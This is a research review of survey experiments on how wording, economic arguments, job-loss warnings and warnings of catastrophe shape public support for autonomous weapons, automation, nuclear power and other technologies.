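The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether wording changes public opinion of autonomous weapons in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the respondents read a question about the weapons in dry military language. The other half read about "lethal robots", a phrase she chose to present the machines as soldiers rather than equipment. A second question used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Most respondents opposed the weapons and most supported the idea of a campaign to ban them, and the wording made almost no difference to either result.

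With 500 people per version, Carpenter could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not an effect as large as the average effect on attitudes in Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled experiments. A more serious limitation is that both versions told people a machine would make the targeting decision. The experiment therefore shows that the word "robot" adds little once people know this, but it didn't test how knowing it affects their opinions.

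Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller study in 2018, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. Again, the "killer robots" label had no significant effect among 1,000 Americans. This result and the earlier one may come from the same survey, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests. The researchers also asked half of the sample about science fiction films and television before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards. The order had no significant effect overall. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when the science fiction questions came first. Other traits of these viewers may explain their opposition.

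Military need had a clearer effect. In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without any context, and 48% opposed them while 38% supported them. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in international law that supporters of a ban had invoked.

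Carpenter disagreed in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), objecting that Horowitz had tested arguments in favour of the weapons but no scenario in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and that he wanted to test how firm the opposition was. His design suits that purpose, but it can't show how far warnings would have increased opposition. Both positions are compatible with the data, since people can object morally to a weapon and still accept it to save soldiers' lives.

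### How much does it matter that the machine decides?

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked people to choose between a tool and an agent. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a military operation against insurgents in Nigeria. Each participant said whether the commander should send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target or one whose computer program would.

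When the text omitted the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it about doubled when the text described the two drones as equally likely to make this mistake, which implies that roughly 13% chose it. When the text described the autonomous drone as modestly less likely to make the mistake, the odds were about ten times higher than with equal risks, which implies about 60%. A larger safety advantage did not significantly increase the odds further.

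Part of the initial opposition came from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying a target and the piloted one a 37% risk. Even when the risks were equal, most people wanted a human to choose the target. For many, this preference must have been weak, because a modest difference in accuracy reversed it. People had to choose one drone, so their answers don't show whether they had a slight preference or a firm moral objection. Perhaps a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer.

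Accountability made less difference than public debate suggests. In another of the team's surveys, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally or morally responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. But telling people that military officers would be accountable for unlawful killings did not significantly raise support for using one.

The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

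A broader survey also suggests that people care about what a machine does and how much control humans keep. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for uses that gave the machine more control and for lethal uses. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The six items described different uses, so the survey did not test the effect of wording.

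### When does agency reassure, and when does it frighten?

Waytz and colleagues propose that a machine that seems to have a mind also seems better at its job, whatever the job is. A car's job is to carry people safely, so passengers are reassured when it seems to have a mind. By the same reasoning, they predicted, but did not test, that a "warbot" would seem more lethal and sinister if it appeared able to think and plan. Their theory doesn't explain why people expected the autonomous drone to be worse than the piloted one at identifying targets. How competent a machine seems may depend on people's experience with it as well as on how it is described. People in the simulator had watched the car drive well, while most people reading about a drone had only their assumptions to go on.

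People's reactions also depend on whom the machine seems likely to harm. The simulator car protected the person judging it, whereas the flu virus threatened the reader, and describing it as the actor raised concern. People supported weapons more readily when the machine protected soldiers on their own side or was less likely to kill civilians.

The effect of describing a machine as having harmful intent is harder to judge from these experiments. Some warnings about advanced AI describe an agent that pursues a hostile goal of its own. None of the experiments on cars or drones described such a machine, and saying that a virus "strikes" only makes it sound as if it wants to do harm.

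Very few experiments on earlier technologies compared agent wording with tool wording for the same machine. Carpenter and Young came closest and found almost no effect. The health experiments kept the facts nearly constant but were about diseases and a gas. The simulator experiment changed the machine's design, and the drone experiments compared different machines. Researchers have since tested humanlike wording on AI. The older evidence gives little reason to expect that replacing "tool" with "agent" would change opinion much. Telling people who makes the decisions, how often the machine errs and whom it could hurt is likely to matter more.

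## What do economic promises and warnings of lost jobs change?

In several experiments, promises of cheaper energy or goods made people more favourable to a technology. Warnings that machines will take jobs often made people more worried. But in most experiments run before generative AI systems such as ChatGPT became widespread, these warnings did little to increase support for government action.

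### Cheaper energy and energy independence

In the 2008 exit poll, a promise of cheaper energy raised support for carbon nanotubes. *From climate crisis to energy crisis* (2025) describes a British experiment that tested a similar promise for renewable energy, a much more familiar technology. The researchers surveyed 2,760 people in early 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy markets. Some participants read a message about affordable energy, energy independence or climate change, and a control group read none of these. The researchers then measured support for policies to help the country adopt renewable energy.

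The affordability and climate messages both raised support, but the independence message had no significant effect overall. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 690 people. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.15, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected.

The independence message raised support on the centre-right and among people who were not concerned about climate change, but not on the left or among people who were concerned. A plausible explanation is that the message gives people who care little about the climate a new reason to want renewable energy, while those who already want it for the climate's sake have less room to become more supportive.

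More surprisingly, the affordability message worked for people with moderate or high incomes but not for those with low incomes, who would presumably benefit most from lower bills. Perhaps they doubted that the savings would reach them. The difference could also be chance, since an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when both respond alike. Fesenfeld and colleagues' reanalysis of climate frames is a reason for caution about both subgroup results.

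The British survey experiment shows that a promise of lower bills can increase support for expanding renewable energy. But all of the policies in the survey promoted the technology, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a promise would weaken support for safety rules.

Research on fracking, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock at high pressure, has tested the effect of the name as well as the arguments. *Public opinion on energy development* (Clarke, Hart and colleagues, 2015) compared "fracking" with "shale oil or gas development". "Fracking" brought to mind more negative thoughts and more thoughts about the environment. The longer phrase names the product, which may draw attention to its benefits. Unlike "killer robots", which had almost no effect in Carpenter's surveys, "fracking" was already the usual name in a long public dispute, and people may have learned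 to associate it with pollution. The comparison can't show how far an economic argument would offset environmental worries, because neither name mentions jobs or cheaper fuel.

Comparable experiments on economic messages about nuclear power are hard to find. The British result may not apply to nuclear power, since few people fear that a wind turbine will cause a disaster.

### Lower prices make automation seem fairer

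Economic promises can also change how people judge a company that replaces workers with machines. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2022. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a new computer-based technology. One group read a news article in which an employee called the change "devastating" and said that up to 150 people would lose their jobs. A second group read that some jobs would be lost, others gained, and that prices could fall. A third group saw four tables of specific changes in prices, jobs and wages, which the researchers varied at random.

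Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the company's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 after the news article, 3.68 after the general description of costs and benefits, and 3.37 after the tables. The gap between the article and the general description is about half a standard deviation, judging by the reported margins of error. Some of that gap may arise because the general description left out the employee's bleak quotation, rather than because it added benefits. The study had no neutral group for comparison.

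Specific figures helped the company less than a vague promise did. The average table showed prices falling by about 21%, a net loss of 33 jobs at the firm and a 25% pay cut for low-skilled workers. Readers of the vague promise may have imagined better outcomes than these.

Price had the largest effect in the tables. Average fairness was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. People also responded to the number of jobs lost or gained and to pay cuts, but not to pay rises. Magistro and colleagues suggest that prices matter so much because everyone is a consumer, whereas a factory's layoffs affect relatively few people. The information about prices may also have been newer to readers, since news about automation is more often about jobs.

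None of this affected what people wanted from government. The three groups gave nearly identical support to eight policies, including retraining, basic income, a tax on automation and limits on trade and immigration. The two smaller groups had about 1,340 people each, so the researchers would probably have detected an effect as small as d = 0.11. Learning about the benefits made automation seem fairer but didn't reduce support for taxing it.

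### Telling people that machines will take jobs

In *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang reports three experiments on warnings about automation. In one, American workers read news articles about the threat to jobs in general and to their own jobs. According to Zhang's later summary in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the articles did not change support for expanding the welfare state or for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Zhang also concluded that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

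Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, notes that the messages led Zhang's participants to correct their beliefs about how much automation threatens American jobs. The participants did not want different policies as a result.

Ladreit ran a similar experiment with 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. Everyone read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. The control version gave no cause for the layoffs, while in the automation version machines would take over part of production. This design separates people's reaction to automation from their reaction to layoffs.

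The table shows, in standard deviations, how answers changed when the article named machines as the cause. Only the change in views about American jobs was statistically significant.

| What Ladreit measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Support for retraining and financial aid | 0.00 |
| Support for regulating and taxing firms | +0.03 |
| Support for tariffs and immigration limits | −0.03 |
| Belief that technology is good for American jobs | −0.08 |
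| Belief that technology is good for one's own job | −0.03 |

Ladreit planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so a moderate effect on policy support is unlikely. The result for retraining and financial aid may be partly a ceiling effect, since about three-quarters of the control group already supported them. That explanation is weaker for regulation and taxes, on which a quarter or more of the control group had no preference. Because the control group also read about layoffs, the experiment doesn't compare a warning about job losses with no warning.

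Other researchers did find more demand for help. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reports that fear of automation led the roughly 4,300 American workers in Golin and Rauh's study to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In an experiment by Lekalake and colleagues, described in Zhang's review, information about automation raised support for a basic income among low-skilled workers.

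The results may conflict partly because people start with different expectations. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave some participants in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on work. The information reduced their worries, but it raised or lowered their demand for policy depending on what they had believed beforehand. An average effect close to zero can therefore result from opposite changes that cancel out.

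### Support for limits on the technology

Retraining and redistribution help workers after they lose their jobs to a technology. Limits on the technology would slow it down, which is closer to what supporters of AI safety policy want.

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked people in Spain about slowing the adoption of new technology and about compensation. Most workers thought new technology had a positive effect on the workplace, and few wanted government to slow its adoption. The worried minority wanted it slowed, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation. An experiment in the same study, which prompted some participants to think about technological change at work, supported this conclusion. Studies that ask only about welfare and retraining may therefore miss the policy that worried people prefer.

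American evidence is less clear. In an experiment reported in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023), messages about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Wu concluded that people remained reluctant to restrict technology, but Ladreit describes Wu as finding that the messages increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. Both could be true if support for limits rose but stayed low.

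### Why don't people blame the machines?

Di Tella and Rodrik compared reactions to several causes of job loss. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Perceptions of US Labor Market Trends* reports that job losses from trade raised demand for protectionism more than job losses of the same size from other causes. Outsourcing to a developing country raised that demand more than outsourcing to a developed one. People evidently reacted to who would benefit from the lost jobs as well as to how many were lost, and automation has no foreign beneficiary for them to resent.

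People may also think that a company has a good reason to automate. In Ladreit's control group, 35.7% said that firms are justified in replacing people with machines that do better work at lower cost. The automation article raised this share by 4.2 percentage points, even though it was about workers losing their jobs. It did not change how fair the layoffs seemed. 84% of people also thought firms should be responsible for helping displaced workers, so many apparently accept automation but expect the company to deal with the consequences.

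People could also blame the wrong cause for lost jobs. In the survey study *Misattributed blame*, Wu argues that people who lose out economically often make this mistake and so demand policies that do little to help them. Correcting the facts may not reduce their hostility to trade and immigration. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that Zhang's participants did not change their minds on either, even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

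Ladreit found some evidence that correction helps. In the control group, people who said a robot had displaced them favoured immigration limits by 0.42 standard deviations more than others did. Among those who read that machines had caused the layoffs, the gap was 0.16 and not statistically significant. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

Political language may be better than bare facts at making automation seem unfair. Magistro and colleagues describe a British experiment (Jeffrey 2021) in which politicised rhetoric about automation strengthened the belief that the resulting inequality would be unfair, and this belief in turn raised support for redistribution. Simply describing job losses did not have that effect. The evidence that the belief raised support is weaker than the evidence that the rhetoric strengthened the belief, because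 Jeffrey randomly assigned only the rhetoric.

### "Other people's jobs"

Many people think automation threatens workers in general but not themselves. In the surveys by Arntz and colleagues, a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading Ladreit's article likewise made people more pessimistic about American jobs but not significantly more pessimistic about their own.

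Some of this confidence is probably misplaced. Zhang reports a correlation as low as 0.11 between workers' forecasts for their own jobs and some economists' forecasts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The economists could be wrong too, but workers in jobs that are easier to automate did not think they faced a higher risk.

Recent hardship may make the threat feel more personal. In an experiment by Jeffrey and Matakos, which Ladreit describes, information about automation and inequality had little effect on most people's views of redistribution, but changed those of people who had recently lost work or been suspended during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ladreit asked whether people had ever been unemployed and found no similar effect, perhaps because a job lost many years ago no longer influences how someone reads the news.

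But feeling safe can't be the whole explanation. One of Zhang's articles was about workers' own jobs, and it didn't change their policy views either. People also support many policies they don't expect to benefit from, such as aid for displaced workers.

### What could government do about it?

People worried about losing jobs to robots may not know what to ask for, because no response to that problem is as familiar as tariffs are for job losses from imports.

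Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that voter turnout in American federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots, but not in those more exposed to import competition, although the two had comparable effects on income. A survey experiment suggested that the difference came from beliefs about whether government intervention would work.

Ladreit tried to change a similar belief. Before reading about the layoffs, one group learned that the World Bank had ranked the American government among the most effective in the world. This improved people's opinion of government but did not increase their support for any of the policies. But people can think a government is competent without knowing of a policy that would protect workers from machines, and Ladreit's text did not suggest one.

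A later experiment combined the warning with a remedy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about automation and AI together. Some read a fictional politician's statement that these technologies would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, followed by a promise of policies to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points (d of about 0.19). An optimistic statement, which predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technologies, lowered it by 2.6 points.

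The pessimistic statement had a clearer effect on people's general wish for intervention than on their support for particular measures. All the statements, including the optimistic one, increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similarly small amounts. However, readers of the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did. Because the warning came with a promise of protection, the experiment can't show whether the warning or the promise made people want intervention.

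Battiston and colleagues also invited participants to sign a real petition on Change.org. They could choose one favouring the technologies, one favouring protecting workers or one combining both aims. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did.

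## Do warnings of catastrophe raise support for controls?

Warnings about lost jobs often made people more worried without changing the policies they wanted. Warnings of mass death might do more because the harm is far greater, but researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how people respond to frightening messages. Some expect fear to move people to act if they also see a remedy that works, while others expect dire messages to provoke denial or helplessness.

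Research on health campaigns, climate change and nuclear weapons offers little evidence that frightening messages usually backfire. But people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without becoming more supportive of controls to prevent it.

### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

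How people respond to a warning depends on whether they see a workable remedy. Those who see one try to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while those who see none try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning as exaggerated. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about excessive drinking, calls these responses danger control and fear control. The model therefore allows for both of the rival expectations, depending on efficacy.

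A person may believe that a treaty would prevent nuclear war but that they can do nothing to bring it about. They would have little reason to campaign for the treaty, but they could still tell a pollster that they support it. Support for a policy may therefore depend mainly on whether people think it would work, while political action also depends on whether they think they can influence the policy.

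### How well do fear appeals work?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 comparisons from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was d = 0.29.

| Studies included | Average d | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
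| All studies | 0.29 | 248 |
| Message said the remedy would work or was achievable | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message did not say so | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Message recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Participants were university students | 0.34 | 145 |
| Participants came from the general population | 0.14 | 45 |
| Message concerned the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

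Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't. But those without one still worked, which contradicts the claim that frightening people without offering a remedy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals significantly backfired on average.

The studies with and without efficacy statements may have differed in other ways. Experiments that varied both threat and efficacy avoid this problem, and the pooled data include several. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on smoking, a more threatening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. In Chu's 1966 study, the effect on behaviour was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was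 high. Some of the smaller experiments show the reverse pattern, but the larger ones give reason to think that the remedy itself matters.

Highly frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones in the 21 comparisons that could test this (d = −0.05), though the uncertainty is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. A warning of total destruction may not persuade people any more than a warning of serious harm.

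In the 71 comparisons that measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00, over three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

One study in the data, by Smart and Fejer (1974), suggests why a warning might do little on a familiar subject. A warning about an invented drug had a very large effect on intentions (d = 1.66), while warnings about marijuana had almost none, whether or not participants already used it. Participants had presumably heard warnings about marijuana before, and some could compare them with their own experience.

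Most of this research concerns personal health, and an effect on someone's intention to quit smoking may not carry over to their views on a law. Behaviour is also harder to change than attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, mostly published since 2020, and found that fear appeals had generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

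### Can dire climate messages increase denial?

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) reported some of the best-known evidence that warnings can backfire. They argued that forecasts of terrible consequences threaten many people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people can protect that belief by deciding the forecasts are wrong.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first of two experiments, in which researchers asked 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. The students then read an article about global warming that ended with either its worst consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the dire ending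 increased scepticism.

The second experiment tried to change how strongly participants believed the world is just. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". After both groups saw a dire climate message, the first group was more sceptical about climate change and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the second.

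These experiments are weak evidence for a general backfire effect. With 45 people in two groups, only a difference of about d = 0.6 or more would be statistically significant, which is larger than most effects in this field. The first experiment had no neutral group. It compared a dire ending with a hopeful one that included solutions, so the students who read the dire ending also missed the solutions. Under the threat-and-efficacy model, that alone would weaken their response.

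The 13 pooled comparisons on the environment or society also point the other way, with a positive average effect. Some people may still respond with denial, since a warning could make firm believers in a just world more sceptical but raise the average by making most other readers more concerned. But two small experiments are not enough evidence that dire messages generally make the public less willing to act.

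### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the suffering of its survivors in Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Campaigners against nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win support for their cause, and conservative commentators feared that it would.

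In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. With so little time between surveys, other news was unlikely to affect the comparison. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people in their homes two weeks before the film, then surveyed the same people afterwards. Fiske (1986) reviewed another study of the film's effects, by Feldman and Sigelman (1985), along with many other studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*.

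The clearest change was that viewers of the film thought more about nuclear war. They also became more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelter and their own chances of surviving, and some studies found that they worried more. In Feldman and Sigelman's survey, thought and worry increased most among less educated viewers. People who hadn't watched the film also thought more about nuclear war, probably because newspapers and broadcasters had discussed the film for weeks. The extra attention faded after several weeks.

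Fiske cites 14 reports, two of them news articles, that found the broadcast had no effect on what people wanted done about nuclear weapons. The studies used national, local and classroom samples, and questioned people minutes to months after the broadcast. Crossen and colleagues found only a surprising increase in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the campaigners opposed. A study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* in 1970 also found that it made people more anxious but did not change their policy preferences.

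None of the large surveys randomly assigned people to watch the film. Viewers chose to watch it, and the publicity also reached people who didn't, so comparing the two groups could understate the film's effect. Surveys taken two weeks beforehand may have missed changes that the early publicity had already caused. These problems make it harder to measure small effects, but a large change in policy views would probably have appeared in at least one of so many studies.

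A ceiling effect may explain part of the result, because about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Still, nearly a quarter could have changed their minds. The film also did not discuss policy, so it gave viewers no new reason to think a particular remedy would work.

Perhaps more importantly, people on both sides could use the film to support their own remedy. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that American policy was already based on the fact that nuclear war was unacceptable. Two days later, Reagan said that everyone already knew nuclear war would be horrible, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". Someone terrified of nuclear war could want fewer weapons, or enough of them to deter an attack, and a warning about the war itself gave no reason to choose one over the other.

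The film's effect on efficacy is less clear. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, while Fiske's review found no effect on this feeling. Schofield and Pavelchak also found that people intended to do more against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film, whereas the threat-and-efficacy model would predict less interest in taking action if people felt more helpless. These intentions led to little political action. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information.

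### What did broad support for a nuclear freeze achieve?

In April 1980, peace groups published a call for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, they planned to win over other peace groups and major interest groups first, then persuade "Middle America" and finally bring the issue into elections.

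Public support for a nuclear freeze either grew quickly or already existed. Overpeck reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in some polls. About as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. Fiske notes that support differed little by age, gender, income or education, but that most people did not want the United States to freeze its weapons alone. These polls can't show how much of the support came from warnings of catastrophe, because there was no comparable group of people who hadn't heard them.

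People supported the freeze without worrying much about nuclear war. Pittsburgh residents put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet Fiske found that most people seldom thought or worried about nuclear war. They backed a freeze when a pollster asked but did not write letters, join groups or sign petitions.

The people who did act had unusual beliefs about what action could achieve. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought that people could survive a war but that citizens couldn't prevent it. Both groups acted on the danger they thought they could control, as the threat-and-efficacy model predicts. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and taking part in a campaign may make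 people feel more effective.

In 1982, voters approved non-binding nuclear freeze measures in most of the places that held them, and the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by only two votes. But the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze, and Reagan, who opposed it, easily won re-election in 1984. Voters who supported a freeze could still have chosen him for other reasons. He could also oppose it without seeming indifferent to nuclear war, because in 1983 he had proposed a missile defence system as another way to protect the country.

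The campaign may still have influenced the government. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* reports that the White House set up a group of officials from several departments to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, so it evidently took the campaign seriously. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner dates the first signs that public protest was affecting policy to early 1981, when West European leaders pressed the administration to resume talks on medium-range missiles. Protest in Europe and diplomatic concerns also played a part, so it is hard to say how much the American campaign contributed.

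### Opinion after nuclear accidents

Nuclear power provides a different kind of test because its disasters actually happened. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Another exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, and three melted down at Fukushima in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011.

American support for new nuclear plants was lower after each accident. In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more plants in 1977, and 46% did soon after Three Mile Island. Approval was 34% soon after Chernobyl. It had recovered to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% just after Fukushima. The bell-curve conversion gives a d of roughly 0.6 for the fall around Three Mile Island and roughly 0.35 for the fall around Fukushima. The earlier polls came two years before Three Mile Island and three years before Fukushima, so other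 events may have contributed to the falls.

General support for using nuclear power was more stable. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) reports these figures:

| Year | Support for using nuclear energy |
|---|---|
| 1994, eight years after Chernobyl | 57% |
| 2001 | Evenly divided |
| 2010, the year before Fukushima | 62% |
| 2016 | Majority opposed |
| 2023 | 55% |
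| 2025 | 61% |

Supporters of nuclear energy outnumbered opponents from 2004 to 2015, including the years just after the Fukushima accident. A majority opposed it only in 2016, and Gallup associates that opposition with low gas prices. If Fukushima had been the main cause, opposition would more likely have peaked soon after the accident than five years later.

Recent polls are even more favourable to nuclear power. In March 2026, Gallup found that 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, the highest share Gallup had recorded. But Gallup (2026) also reports that 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, down from 63% in 2001, while 45% favoured one, up from 34%.

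The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77% of 1,016 Americans favoured nuclear energy in May 2026, up from about half in 1983. Part of the gap between this and Gallup's results may arise because Bisconti used an online panel and the answers for and against add up to 100%, which leaves nobody undecided. The survey's report also advises supporters of nuclear energy on how to persuade people, so it isn't a neutral source.

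People's need for energy may explain the recovery better than fading memories of accidents. *Nuclear Cognition*, the Breakthrough Institute's review of 50 years of research, concluded that the benefits people see in nuclear energy predict support better than the risks they see, and that long-term changes in opinion follow concern about energy shortages. The institute is a think tank that favours nuclear power, but Bisconti's survey fits its account. Among people who considered energy a very serious problem, 44% strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. This is a correlation, and people who already like nuclear power may be more likely to describe energy as a problem.

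Accidents and warning messages are hard to compare. An accident is evidence that a disaster can happen, whereas a reader can dismiss a warning as speculation. News coverage of an accident continues for weeks and includes reassurances from officials and companies as well as warnings. Governments and companies may also respond by changing how they run plants, in which case later opinion reflects those changes as well as the accident. Almost everyone hears about a major accident, so there is no control group.

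People also learn from an accident whether it did more or less harm than they had feared. A warning of human extinction can't be tested this way, because no one would survive.

Most of these polls asked whether the country should use or build nuclear plants, not how strictly it should regulate them. Opposing new plants is close to supporting a pause in building, so the CBS results suggest that accidents can increase support for at least that kind of control. But people can like a technology and still want it controlled. In Bisconti's survey, 87% agreed with renewing the licences of plants that "continue to meet federal safety standards". That condition makes the statement easy to accept, and the result doesn't show whether people wanted stricter standards.

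### What changes after a warning or a disaster?

A vivid warning is likely to make people worry more, at least for a few weeks. The clearest evidence comes from fear-appeal experiments, and several of the studies of *The Day After* support it. But worry matters less in practice than it seems to, since most Americans supported a nuclear freeze even though they rarely worried about nuclear war.

Support for a technology can fall sharply after a real disaster, but it can recover when people want what the technology provides. Nuclear weapons offer ordinary people no everyday benefit, so research on them can't show how people weigh a warning of catastrophe against a useful product.

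The evidence that catastrophic warnings increase support for controls is the weakest of the three. The nuclear freeze campaign shows that most people can support a strict control on a catastrophic technology, but not that warnings persuaded them. Fear-appeal research suggests that a warning would work better if it came with a specific law and a reason to believe the law would work, but this is an inference from studies mostly about personal health. None of the studies of nuclear war or climate change described here randomly assigned people to read about a catastrophe with or without a proposed law and then measured support for that law.

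## What happens when opponents reply and parties take sides?

Companies that make a technology are likely to answer campaigners who warn about it, but most of the experiments on nanotechnology, lost jobs and frightening messages left out such replies. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, a researcher who had tested health messages about climate change describes James Druckman's criticism of this omission and accepts that the tests probably overestimated how much the messages changed attitudes.

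The average effect in Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled data fell to 0.18 when people saw competing frames, but outcomes varied widely. Opposing messages cancelled each other out in the 2008 exit poll, while the warning kept most of its effect in the 2021 experiment on solar geoengineering.

### When do opposing messages cancel out?

Chong and Druckman's 2007 explanation is that people who hear both sides of an argument are more likely to compare them, so the strength of each message matters more. A strong message is one that people find relevant and convincing. Two equally strong opposing messages should roughly cancel out, leaving people close to the opinion they would have held anyway. If one is stronger, opinion should move towards it. Repetition should matter less than strength, because repeating a weak argument doesn't give people a better reason to accept it.

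To test this, the two researchers first measured the strength of a set of arguments by asking people to rate them. They then randomly assigned other adults and students to read different combinations of arguments about either a proposal to limit urban growth or a rally by an extremist group. On urban growth, the strong arguments were that limits would protect open space and that they would raise housing costs. The weak ones were that limits would build stronger communities and that ordinary voters weren't competent to decide the question. Some participants read a single argument, some read an argument more than once, and others read arguments from both sides.

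Strong arguments changed opinion, but weak ones mostly didn't, even when repeated. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. When a weak argument faced a strong one, some readers moved further towards the strong side than if they had read the strong argument alone. A carmaker that answers a warning about fatal crashes by praising its cars' elegant design might therefore do worse than one that says nothing.

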